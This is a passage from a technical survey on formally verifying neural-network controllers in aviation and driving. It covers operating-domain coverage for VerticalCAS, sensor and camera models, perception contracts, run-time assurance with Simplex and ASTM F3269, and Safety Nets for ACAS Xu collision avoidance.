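Physics can also rule out combinations, without relying on which flights somebody happened to record. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) use this in a method for checking whether test data cover a whole ODD. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, apply it to VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system that advises pilots to climb or descend. The method has five steps:

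1. Combine parameters that describe similar conditions, such as the type and intensity of rain. VerticalCAS has so few parameters that this was unnecessary.
2. Find out which parameters depend on each other, and whether the dependence follows from physical laws or has to be estimated from data.
3. Turn these dependencies into constraints that remove impossible or harmless combinations.
4. Divide each remaining parameter into intervals, called bins, with smaller bins where safety is more sensitive to the value.
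5. Count the combinations of bins that contain at least one data point, and list the empty ones so that engineers can create scenarios for them.

The five inputs of VerticalCAS are the relative altitude (100 bins), the vertical speeds of the two aircraft (32 bins each), the time to their closest approach (60 bins) and the previous advisory (9 bins). These bins give 55,296,000 combinations. Stefani and colleagues used a single bin for the intruder's vertical speed, because the simulated intruders all flew level, and another for the previous advisory, because it does not describe the geometry of the encounter. This left 192,000 combinations.

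Their main physical constraint limits the vertical gap between the aircraft. The ownship can climb or descend at up to 3,200 feet per minute, or 53.3 feet per second, and a vertical gap below 100 feet counts as a near collision. With τ seconds left, the largest gap that can still lead to a near collision is 100 + 53.3τ feet, up to the ODD's limit of 1,500. At 10 seconds this is 633 feet, so the researchers excluded larger gaps. They also removed encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically, leaving 76,416 combinations.

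They then checked 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations. The data had at least one point in 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations (3.36%) and in 2,001 of the 76,416 (2.62%). Nobody had designed the simulations for coverage, so the low percentages are little evidence about the method, but they do show that a large data set can leave most of a small domain empty.

Like a proof, the reduction depends on assumptions about the world. If the intruder may also descend at 3,200 feet per minute, the gap can close twice as fast, and the limit at 10 seconds rises from 633 to 1,167 feet. Stefani and colleagues point out that the constraint must change in this case. Their removal of diverging encounters is harder to defend, because a faulty network could tell a descending aircraft to climb back towards the intruder above it. Tests that start only from converging or level flight might miss this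 error.

Coverage is also much weaker than proof. One scenario is enough to cover a bin, even if the network gives the wrong advice in it. A verifier could instead check every input in the bin. Collins Aerospace presents such a method in a session published by MathWorks. It divides the input space into smaller and smaller regions and tries to prove that the network's error stays below a threshold throughout each one. The method is intended for networks with few inputs and known bounds.

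*Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA)* (2023), by Collins Aerospace and the European aviation regulator EASA, concluded that such tools needed further development before they could handle networks with many inputs.

In a companion DLR study, *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) examine whether data occur in the right proportions. They first choose a target distribution for each parameter, preferably from real flights, though here they had to rely on expert judgement. They then check that every bin contains data and compare the data with the target using two statistical measures. One is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of P log(P/Q) over all bins, where P is a bin's share of the target and Q is its share of the data. It is zero if the two distributions match, and they treat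 0.5 or more as a failure.

The data for relative altitude filled 89.65% of the bins but had a divergence of 1.04 from the target. Most simulated encounters took place at relative altitudes within 500 feet, while the target spread them across 2,800 feet in each direction. The researchers attribute this partly to the target being too broad. The time to closest approach matched its target closely, with a divergence of 0.0002.

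These proportions matter for testing and for statistical claims, but a proved property holds for rare and common inputs alike. It is more worrying for a proof that the data extended far beyond the declared ranges. The recorded times to closest approach spanned 375% of the declared range, partly because recording continued after the aircraft had passed each other. Intruder speeds in a related system spanned 469% of their declared range. A proof over the declared ranges would not have covered many inputs from the developers' own simulations.

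### Whether people and networks divide the world in the same way

In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, a position paper for the 2024 SAFECOMP conference on computer safety, Ryan and McDermid doubt that describing the operating domain more carefully will solve the problem. People describe a driving domain by its roads, weather and other road users, but a network receives arrays of numbers, and what it has learned from them may not follow these categories. They show a piece of street art that an image-recognition network labelled as a bus, a mistake that no sensible list of weather and road types would have predicted. Fog is hard for human drivers, but other conditions may cause a network more errors.

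They conclude that tightening the human description will at best "plug a few more holes", and may create false confidence. They would rather examine the trained network to find out where it actually works, and then design safeguards for the gaps. They admit they don't know how feasible this is. Somebody would have to translate the network's internal categories into terms that safety engineers can use, and might have to do it again after each retraining.

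This criticism is much weaker for a network like those in ACAS Xu, whose inputs are the distances, angles and speeds an engineer would use to describe an encounter. A verifier can even do some of the examination that Ryan and McDermid want, by splitting the domain into small boxes and mapping, in feet and degrees, where the property holds and where it fails. No comparable map exists for a camera network, whose inputs are pixel values.

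### Convex hulls in high dimensions

The convex hull of the training set also fits images poorly. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that when data have more than about 100 dimensions, a new sample almost never lies in this hull. A point is outside the hull if it is more extreme than every training point in even one direction, and the number of directions in which this can happen grows very quickly with dimension. They cite a theorem that, for points drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull as d grows if there are fewer than about 2^(d/2)/d samples. For d = 100, this is about 11 trillion samples.

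They also tested real images. A trained network converted each image into 512 numbers, and they picked 10, 20 or 30 of these at random. The table gives the share of test images inside the hull of the training images.

| Images | 10 dimensions | 20 dimensions | 30 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR (small photographs) | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 90% | 26% | 1% |

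Images may have a low true dimension because they vary in only a few ways, such as lighting and viewpoint. Balestriero and colleagues found that this doesn't help if the data lie on a curved surface. For example, a single angle fixes each point on a circle, yet no point on the circle lies in the convex hull of other points on it.

A box has the opposite problem of containing too much. If inputs were independent, a new sample would set a new maximum or minimum for any one input with probability 2/(N + 1), where N is the number of training samples. With 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, as in CIFAR, a new image would stay within all the observed ranges about 88% of the time. Real pixels are not independent, but the comparison with the hull is still informative. The hull excludes nearly all new photographs, along with most images of random noise. The box contains most new photographs,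 but it also contains a vast number of noise images, and few useful properties are true of every image in it.

A network won't necessarily fail on inputs outside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues stress that successful image networks work there all the time, and they were arguing against the belief that networks succeed by staying inside. New images may also be fairly close to the hull. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) puts the extent of extrapolation for CIFAR-10 at about 27% of the hull's diameter. That may reassure someone who wants to explain the network's accuracy, but it is little help to a verifier, because enlarging the hull by that much in every direction would bring back a huge number of meaningless images.

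The most direct reply is Bonnasse-Gahot's *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (2022). He trained a second network, called an autoencoder, to compress the 128 numbers in an image network's last hidden layer and then reconstruct them. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to preserve the image network's accuracy. In this compressed space, nearly all test images lay inside the hull of the training images. With 16 numbers, about half did, so he could compare images inside and outside the hull. Distance to the nearest training image predicted mistakes better than hull membership did. The network was more likely to misclassify an image far from any training image, even if it lay inside the hull, and could still correctly classify one just outside.

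For networks with a few physical inputs, then, engineers have a reasonable chance of defining a domain that contains nearly every input the network will receive, provided they keep revising it as cases like El Alto turn up. For camera images, a verifier can't check the images using only a hull in a compressed space. Engineers would also need a function that turns points in that space into the images a camera would produce, and the proof would depend on that function being accurate.

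## Modelling the sensor between the world and the network

A sensor model describes which inputs the network could receive for each state of the world, such as an aircraft's position on a runway. One kind is a function that turns world states into the images a camera would produce. With a sensor model, a verifier can take a range of world states and check the network's response to every input the model allows.

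A sensor model is part of Jackson's W, the description of the environment, and it can be wrong in the same way as his figure for the lift's brake. Researchers have built such models from the geometry of lenses, networks that generate images, limits on the perception error, and tables of measured mistakes. Each kind supports some form of proof, but only observation can show that a real camera behaves like the model.

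### Fog and glare in pixel values

Even light fog takes a photograph out of the small ball that a local robustness proof covers. Suppose each pixel becomes a blend of 80% scene and 20% fog, and the fog has brightness 200 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A dark pixel of brightness 40 then becomes 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 200 = 72, a change of 32. The competition benchmarks described earlier allow changes of 1 to 8.

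Enlarging the ball to a radius of 32 doesn't solve the problem, because the ball lets every pixel change independently and so, like a box around the training images, also includes a vast number of noise images. Fog changes all the pixels together, so one number, its thickness, describes the whole family of foggy images.

Glare is worse, since it can turn a dark pixel fully white. On a new runway there is no stored photograph to put at the centre of the ball. As Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, point out, work on pixel noise leaves out changes such as different lighting or skid marks. (Sydney Katz, who led this study, is not the Guy Katz who led *Reluplex*.)

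### Cameras described by geometry

If a scene is simple enough, an engineer can calculate the image from the laws of optics. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) does this for an aircraft approaching a runway. It uses an ideal pinhole camera, in which a point's sideways position in the image equals the focal length times its sideways distance, divided by its distance ahead. With the paper's focal length of 400 millimetres, a runway edge 20 metres to the side appears 8 millimetres from the centre of the image when it is 1,000 metres ahead, and 16 millimetres from the centre when it is 500 metres ahead.

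Verifiers work best on ReLU networks, which cannot compute this division exactly. Santa Cruz and Shoukry avoid it by describing the aircraft's state through the points where the ends of the runway's edge lines appear in the image. Deciding which pixels each line crosses then takes only sums and tests of whether two numbers have the same sign. ReLU units can carry out those tests because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The researchers model the camera as a network with weights set by hand, using 68 units per pixel for each line, or about 35,000 units for a 16 × 16 image with two edge lines. They connect its output to the input of the landing controller, and an ordinary verifier can treat the pair as a single network that takes the aircraft's state and returns a steering command.

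Researchers trained a small controller and checked that it would keep the aircraft out of one unsafe region during the approach. The method divides the possible states into 4,096 regions, and the verifier took an average of 76 seconds per region, so checking them one after another would take about three and a half days. The analysis covered 20 steps, or two seconds of flight.

This camera model is a formula that contains no statistical estimates. Adapting it to a new runway requires only changing the width and length and running the verifier again. However, the model reduces the scene to two white lines on a black background, with no fog, skid marks, lens distortion or other traffic. Santa Cruz and Shoukry say that it cannot represent noise in the image. If a glint turns one extra pixel white, the proof doesn't cover the resulting image. Engineers could add a program that reduces real photographs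 to clean edge lines, but then the proof would depend on that program working in bad weather.

### Cameras learned from images

Katz and colleagues replaced the formula with a trained network. In their study, a Cessna 208B taxis down a runway at 5 metres per second while a camera on its wing takes pictures. From each picture, a network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line (p) and the angle between its heading and the runway (θ). The controller sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ.

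The researchers collected 10,000 images from a flight simulator, all from one 200-metre stretch of one runway, and used them to train a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN consists of a generator, which makes images, and a discriminator, which is trained to distinguish them from the training images. The generator takes p, θ and two further numbers called latent variables, which account for differences between images taken at the same p and θ, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view. When the generator's output feeds the perception network, the combined network has four inputs instead of 128 pixels, and an engineer can set a range for each input.

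Katz and colleagues divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell they computed every steering command that any generated image could cause, then followed the aircraft from cell to cell. If the aircraft starts on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, the set of states it can reach shrinks within 16 seconds to a small region near the centre line and stays there. They could not rule out that an aircraft starting near the edge and pointing outwards would leave the runway. These closed-loop properties are much closer than φ3 to what a pilot cares about.

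The guarantee covers only images that the generator can make. To check how well these match the camera's images, the researchers searched for the generated image closest to each training image and measured the distance between the two. This showed that one generator they tried produced almost only views from between the dashes of the centre line. A proof using that generator would have been valid, but it would have covered very few images in which the dashes are visible. The researchers also narrowed the range of the latent variables from ±1 to ±0.8, because images generated near the limits often looked unnatural. This was sensible, but it made the size of the verified domain depend partly on their judgement of which images looked right.

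The comparison used the images on which the generator was trained, so it could not show how well the generator would do in rain or at another airport. Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work. The images were also reduced from 200 × 360 pixels in colour to 8 × 16 in greyscale. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) lists this reduction among the simplifications that made the study tractable, along with replacing the original generator with a smaller network that imitates it.

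*Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (Wu, Tagomori and colleagues, 2022) stays closer to local robustness. It keeps the stored photograph but replaces the ball around it with a set of altered versions, produced by a generator that has learned from examples of fog, blur or other changes. The generator takes the photograph and a latent vector of length at most δ, and a larger δ permits a stronger alteration. The table shows for how many of 100 correctly classified photographs the verifier proved that no permitted alteration changes the network's answer.

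| Alteration of small colour photographs | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| Brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| Contrast | 97 | 95 | 77 |
| Fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

The fall in the fog row suggests where a developer should collect more training data. It is weaker evidence that the network fails in fog, because some proofs may be missing only because of the 20-minute time limit. A bigger difficulty for an operator is that δ has no physical unit. The generator scales it differently for each photograph, so nobody can convert "δ = 0.2" to a visibility in metres and compare it with an airport's weather report.

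Wu and colleagues cite a theorem that a generator of this kind, if trained well enough, comes close to nearly all real examples of the alteration. They concede that the theorem's conditions may not hold in practice and want people to inspect the generated images. When a proof fails and produces a counterexample, an engineer can look at that image and judge whether the classifier made a mistake or the generator drew something that isn't fog.

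*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) addresses the problem of units by recording the physical conditions, such as the lighting, under which a driving simulator renders each training image, and using them as the latent variables. A box of latent values then describes a range of conditions that an engineer can read. The paper's camera model for colour images has 29,000 parameters. On a standard measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical, its images score 0.823 against images kept out of training, while those from an earlier generator with 3.86 million parameters score 0.489.

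The test case is a car that must stop before a stationary obstacle. A grid divides the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. A cell counts as verified if the car stops in time from every state in it, and as falsified if the researchers found a state in it from which the car does not stop in time.

| Camera model and verification method | Verified | Falsified | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
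| Earlier greyscale generator, earlier method | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Earlier greyscale generator, new method | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| New colour model, new method | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

Most of the falsified cells probably reflect the simulated car's physical limits. The car can brake at no more than 7.93 metres per second squared, and in nearly a third of the starting states, it is too close and moving too fast for any controller to stop it in time.

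There has been progress since 2024, but the complete result in the second row is for the older generator, whose images resemble the simulator's much less than those of the new model (it scores 0.449). For the colour images, Akinwande and colleagues also replaced the original distance estimator with a type that is easier to verify. In a comparison on images kept out of training, an estimator of this type had an average error of 0.38 metres, compared with 0.17 metres for one of the original type and size. A developer who wants a proof may therefore have to accept a less accurate network or a less realistic model of the camera.

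Their proofs let the conditions change at every step, 20 times a second, which allows more variation than real weather produces. But all the images come from a simulator, and Akinwande and colleagues say that no formal guarantee connects the model to the camera it replaces.

### Limits on the perception error

A controller can work without the camera image if it gets an accurate enough estimate, and engineers can often calculate how accurate the estimate must be. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 40 metres to stop. The controller checks the network's estimate of the distance every tenth of a second, and as soon as the estimate is 50 metres or less, it brakes fully until the car stops. The car covers 2 metres between checks. Underestimates only make the car brake early. If the network never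 overestimates the distance by more than 8 metres, the true distance is still above 50 − 8 − 2 = 40 metres when braking starts, and the car stops in time.

The limit of 8 metres is a simple perception contract. Sayan Mitra's group, including Chiao Hsieh and Angello Astorga, developed the idea and applied it to keeping a car in its lane. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it for a set R of safe states in which the system should remain, and a set of environments, such as kinds of weather. The contract M assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of acceptable estimates, and it has to meet two conditions:

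1. Conformance: in every state in R and every environment in the set, the network's estimate lies in M(x).
2. Correctness: from every state in R, the controller keeps the system in R, whichever estimate from M(x) it receives.

Correctness involves only the controller and the vehicle's motion, so ordinary methods can prove it without modelling images. Conformance depends on the network, the camera and the weather, and researchers check it by comparing estimates with true states in test data. A wide contract makes conformance easier but correctness harder to prove. If the car in the example had to tolerate an overestimate of 15 metres, the controller would have to start braking at 57 metres.

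Contracts also help engineers find the conditions in which a system is unsafe. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) describes an algorithm that adjusts a contract using test data and the safety requirement, and applies it to an aircraft landing on a runway and a drone flying through gates. The analysis finds the states and conditions in which the aircraft can land safely, and it can also identify conditions that may make landing unsafe, such as a low sun.

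The true state is unknown while the car is driving, so Miao and colleagues use a contract in the opposite direction, from estimate to true state. They train a second network to take an estimate and return a set of states that could have produced it. The controller then acts on the most dangerous state in the set. They prove that this keeps the car in R as long as the set always contains the true state.

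They tested the method on simulated cars that had to keep their lane and their distance from the vehicle ahead. Three tracks, three controllers and six kinds of weather gave 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, all 54 were safe. With the real perception networks, all nine scenarios in clear weather were safe, and all 45 in rain or fog ended in a collision or a lane departure. The correction made 33 of the 45 safe and lengthened the journeys by only 2.8% on average. In the other 12, according to the logs, the set did not contain the true state, so the theorem did not apply.

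This is a good example of a proof whose failures can be traced to a premise. However, on test data from new scenarios, the set contained the true state for only 91.2% of the samples. If the driving logs were similar, the premise was also false at times in many of the 33 rescued runs, which ended safely even though the theorem did not guarantee it. The outcome also depended heavily on the controller. In the same rain and fog, the correction rescued all 15 scenarios with one controller but only 6 of 15 with another. The controller affects which states the car gets into, and perception may be much worse in some states than in others, so a conformance rate measured with one controller may not hold for another.

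Testers can show that the real camera breaks the contract with a single recorded estimate and a reliable measurement of the true distance, if the pair falls outside the limit. A generated camera is harder to refute because people have to decide how close a real image must be to a generated one.

### Tables of measured mistakes

A contract distinguishes only between estimates within the limit and estimates outside it. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) instead measure how often each mistake occurs. They studied TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that uses full 360 × 200 colour images to keep an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. They sorted its estimates into five classes of position and three of heading, and counted its mistakes on 11,108 images. Of the 7,035 images in which the aircraft was pointing straight ahead,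 the network classified 67.5% correctly, 30.4% as "pointing left" and 2.1% as "pointing right".

Replacing the camera and the network with these percentages gives a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one and on chance. A program called a probabilistic model checker can then compute the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns more than 35 degrees from the taxiway's direction.

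Two steps, worked by hand from the published rates and steering rules, show how the calculation works. The aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead. There is about a 27% chance that a misreading makes it turn right, mainly because the network estimates that it is pointing left. The aircraft is then right of the line and pointing right. From there, the chance that another misreading makes it turn right again is about 3.7%, and in this coarse model the second turn takes it past 35 degrees. The chance of this sequence is 0.27 × 0.037, or about 1%.

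The calculation is exact, but its inputs are estimates. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the test images are a representative, independent sample and that the mix of conditions never changes. The model also treats each mistake as independent of the previous ones. But low sun that makes a straight aircraft appear to point left will still be there at the next image, and could cause the same mistake again. If the second misreading in the example became ten times as likely after the first, the 1% would become 10%.

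The data can also miss rare mistakes. None of the 398 images taken far to the left of the line led the network to place the aircraft on the right, but the true rate of this error could still be as high as 0.75% at the 95% confidence level. Păsăreanu and colleagues computed confidence intervals for the final probabilities, but they left out transitions that never occurred in the data. The computation also became too slow beyond four steps.

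*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) addresses the assumption that conditions stay the same. It gives each error probability a range instead of a single value and computes the lowest success rate within these ranges. The ranges are wide enough to contain the true probabilities with a chosen level of confidence. When the system moves to a new environment, fresh data collected there are used to calculate the probability that the new error rates fall within the old ranges. An operator would get a two-part statement, such as "we are 70% confident that the model still applies, and if it does, the system succeeds at least 58% of the time".

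One experiment tested this on a simulated agent that has to reach a target whose position it knows only roughly, using artificial errors and no camera. The model checker calculated a success rate between 58% and 100%. In four environments like the original, the agent always succeeded, and the confidence that the model still applied was between 65% and 78%. In ten environments where the position estimates had a large constant error, the success rate was between 2.5% and 50.5%, and the confidence was always zero.

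The method separated the two groups perfectly, but Peper and colleagues had left out environments with smaller errors because they could not establish whether the model still applied there. Gradual changes, such as a lens slowly getting dirty, would probably start in this middle range. The reported confidence is also the median over all states, so the model may fit badly in up to half of them. Even so, this is the only one of these approaches that quantifies the doubt about its own sensor model, which is more useful to an operator than a theorem that stops applying without warning.

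### Readings that are in range but false

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The accident is a clear case of a false input that looks normal, although the aircraft used no neural network. Two sensors on the nose measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls. Indonesian investigators found that a repair shop had miscalibrated the left sensor, which read about 21 degrees too high. A flight-control function called MCAS relied on that sensor alone and repeatedly pushed the nose down.

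Suppose the sensor reports 25 degrees. A healthy sensor gives this reading in a stall, and a sensor with a 21-degree error gives it in ordinary flight at 4 degrees. A range check receives the same number in both cases, so it must treat them alike. Rejecting the reading disables the function in the stall Boeing designed it for, and accepting the reading lets the fault through. A narrower range or a more sophisticated test can't distinguish the two cases from this reading alone. Neither can an out-of-distribution detector, which estimates whether an input is unlike the training data, because 25 degrees resembles readings in that data.

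Perception networks produce false readings even when the hardware works. In the TaxiNet study, none of the 11,108 estimates placed the aircraft off the taxiway or turned too far, so a range check would have passed every one. Yet the network output the wrong position class for 38% of the images and the wrong heading class for 30%. Some of these errors are small, since an aircraft near the border between two classes can easily be misclassified, but a controller that receives "pointing left" will still steer right.

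Additional information can expose a false reading. Comparing the left and right sensors on flight 610, which disagreed by about 21 degrees, would have shown that at least one was wrong. Separate measurements help less when they share a cause of error, as two cameras do in the same fog.

Engineers can also use a sensor model to find the danger before anyone flies. If they assume that the sensor is accurate to within 2 degrees, a reading of 25 means a true angle between 23 and 27, and they can prove that pushing the nose down is right. If they also allow for a fault that adds up to 21 degrees on top of that error, the true angle could be anywhere from 2 to 27. Pushing the nose down is necessary at 27 degrees but dangerous at 2, so the proof fails for every controller that relies on this sensor alone.

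## The view that the domain should be enforced in operation

A proof that depends on a premise is still useful if the system can detect when the premise fails. Engineers who take this view keep the verified domain narrow. They add a run-time monitor to check the premises and a fallback that takes over when the monitor raises an alarm. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends this combination for systems too complex to verify completely, because design, testing and proof before deployment always leave some situations that nobody anticipated.

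### Range checks

The simplest monitor is a range check, which compares each input with its lower and upper bounds. Even this check can be written incorrectly. Floating-point arithmetic has a special value called "not a number", which results from operations such as dividing zero by zero, and every "less than" or "greater than" comparison with it is false. A program for property φ3 that raises an alarm if the distance is below 1,500 feet or above 1,800 feet will therefore let this value through, whereas one that accepts the distance only if it is at least 1,500 feet and at most 1,800 feet will reject it.

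Engineers also have to decide what happens to a value that fails the check. Some programs clip it to the nearest limit, so that an intruder at 1,900 feet enters the network as an intruder at 1,800 feet. The clipped input meets the proof's first premise because it is inside the box, but it violates the second because it no longer matches the real situation. It is safer to mark the value as invalid and use the fallback.

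A range check is practical only if the box covers most of normal operation. The box for φ3 is such a tiny part of the training ranges that a monitor built on it alone would raise an alarm in almost every encounter. Engineers who enforce the domain therefore still have to find a large domain in which a useful property holds.

### The Simplex design

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then took control, rolled the wings level and pulled up. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this rescue to introduce run-time assurance, in which a trusted mechanism overrides an untrusted controller when safety requires it. The untrusted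 controller can be a person, as it was here, or a neural network.

The best-known form of run-time assurance is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. It has an advanced controller that performs well but has not been fully verified, a simpler controller that engineers trust, and a monitor that switches from the advanced controller to the simpler one.

The monitor has to switch before the danger becomes unavoidable. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can save it. If the car is at distance d from the wall, travels at speed v and can brake at a rate a, it can stop in time only if

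v² ≤ 2ad

The states that satisfy this condition form the safe set. If the monitor always switches to full braking before the car leaves this set, the car never hits the wall, whatever the advanced controller does.

This guarantee is a closed-loop property, and it requires no proof about the neural network. Engineers have to verify the monitor, the switch and the fallback, but Hobbs and colleagues point out that retraining the network doesn't require repeating this work. They add that the method should increase the confidence a controller already deserves, not replace it.

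The guarantee still assumes a braking rate, and ice can make that assumption false, just as wear did for the lift's brake. Engineers can allow for a range of braking rates, but the monitor must then intervene earlier.

Researchers have also relaxed the original design, in which the fallback stays in control permanently after a switch. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) let the network resume control and retrain it during operation. One of their case studies is an artificial pancreas. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replace the advance proof about the fallback with checks during operation, so that even the fallback can be a neural network. They prove that the design is safe, and in a case study it prevented collisions in groups of F-16s even though the networks occasionally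 issued unsafe commands.

### The ASTM standard

Aircraft developers can follow a published standard for this approach, ASTM F3269, first issued in 2017. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), is mainly for unmanned aircraft with functions, including machine learning, that lack the usual evidence of careful development. It adds an input manager to the monitor, switch and fallback of the Simplex design. The input manager checks that readings are within range and compares related measurements with each other, which can expose some false readings that a range check misses.

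The standard requires two boundaries. The outer one separates acceptable from unacceptable behaviour, and crossing it counts as a failure of the whole arrangement. Crossing the inner one triggers the fallback. The gap between them has to be wide enough to allow for every delay, from the sensor measurement to the end of the recovery.

Developers must also calculate where the protection works. If D_M is the set of operating points where some monitor can detect misbehaviour, and D_F is the set where some fallback can keep the aircraft safe, the protected set is

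D = D_M ∩ D_F

Suppose a network flies a drone at altitudes from 0 to 10,000 feet. The monitor works above 300 feet, but the recovery manoeuvre needs 800 feet of height, so the drone is protected only between 800 and 10,000 feet. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who worked on the revision, says the standard requires developers to close the gap below 800 feet with a new monitor or fallback, or to forbid the network to operate there.

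The ODD therefore depends partly on the fallback. A developer could prove a property of the network at every altitude from 0 to 10,000 feet and still have to keep the network off below 800 feet.

### Safety Nets for collision avoidance

Collision avoidance offers an unusually precise fallback, because the networks approximate a table that already contains the right answers. A Safety Net combines a network with the part of the table that the network gets wrong. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, built such systems at DLR in four steps:

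1. Train networks on every point of the table's grid. Memorising the table is the aim here, so the usual worry about overfitting doesn't arise.
2. Run the networks at every grid point and compare their advisories with the table's.
3. Store each point where the two differ, together with the table's advisory.
4. In flight, round the current situation to the nearest grid point. If that point is in the store, return the stored advisory. Otherwise, run the network.

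They applied this to two simplified, open-source systems based on the ACAS X systems. HCAS advises turns, and VCAS (called VerticalCAS in the coverage study described earlier) advises climbs and descents. Sizes are in mebibytes (MiB), each slightly more than a million bytes.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Points where the networks match the table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
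| Stored exceptions (approximate) | 7,500 | 814,000 |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The combined system agrees with the table at every grid point, however poor the networks are. A worse network only makes the store larger. This is valuable because a network can be accurate on average and still make errors where they matter most. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) reports that neural networks for ACAS Xu match the table in only about 57% to 70% of the situations that require an avoidance manoeuvre.

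The reduction in size is less impressive than the reported figures suggest, because the tables that Christensen and colleagues compressed were much smaller than the one they use for comparison. They compare their totals with the 4,096 MiB that a full ACAS X table needs, and report a reduction of almost three orders of magnitude for HCAS and slightly more than one for VCAS. But a Safety Net returns only an advisory, and a plain array with one byte for the best advisory at each grid point would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, less than the Safety Nets themselves. They estimate that a more compact store would cut VCAS to about 20 MiB. They also warn that a system covering the full aviation standards would be considerably larger, with up to 10,000 times as many grid points per network.

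Returning only an advisory also discards the scores. ACAS Xu averages those scores over several possible positions of the intruder, so a Safety Net in the real system would need another way to handle uncertain measurements.

### Between grid points and outside the table

An intruder's position is almost never exactly on a grid point. An earlier Safety Net, described in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey and colleagues, 2021), dealt with this by verifying continuous boxes whose corners are neighbouring grid points. For each box, a verifier tried to prove that every advisory the network can give anywhere in the box is one that the table gives at some corner. If the proof failed, the box went into the store.

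In 87% of the boxes, the table gives the same advisory at all corners, so a verified network must give that advisory throughout the box. The proof is weaker in the other boxes, because if the table gives a left turn at some corners and a right turn at others, the network may choose either one anywhere in the box.

This guarantee took a lot of computation. The researchers verified 304,000 boxes for a single case, in which no time is left until vertical separation is lost and the aircraft are flying at 438 and 414 feet per second. The slower verifiers, which handled the boxes that a faster one couldn't decide, took 48 to 63 hours for each set of networks. The DLR study covers more cases, but its guarantee applies only to the grid points.

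Between those points, the DLR design relies on rounding. The HCAS grid jumps from 5,000 to 7,000 feet, so an intruder at 5,900 feet counts as one at 5,000. The bearings are 9 degrees apart, so the rounded bearing can be wrong by up to 4.5 degrees, a sideways error of about 390 feet at a distance of 5,000 feet. Intruders 4 degrees to the left and 4 degrees to the right both count as straight ahead and produce the same advisory, even if they call for opposite turns. Like clipping in a range check, rounding keeps every input in the verified domain but may misrepresent the encounter. The original system blends the scores of neighbouring grid points, so its scores change more gradually. Christensen and colleagues leave a guarantee over continuous intervals to future work.

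Outside the table, the nearest grid point may be far away. The HCAS table ends at 56,000 feet, so the rounding rule would treat an intruder 80,000 feet away as if it were 56,000 feet away, unless a range check rejected the input first. An early warning about a distant aircraft is probably harmless.

Speed is a more serious problem. The HCAS table is based on both aircraft flying at 200 feet per second, while the ACAS Xu standard allows for speeds up to about 1,013. Two aircraft flying head-on from 5,000 feet apart meet after 12.5 seconds at the assumed speed and about 2.5 seconds at the higher one. HCAS networks have no speed input, so a range check on their inputs can't detect the difference. The developer needs a separate check on measured speeds and, for aircraft that fail it, a fallback other than the stored table entries, which are based on the same assumed speed.

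### Out-of-distribution detectors

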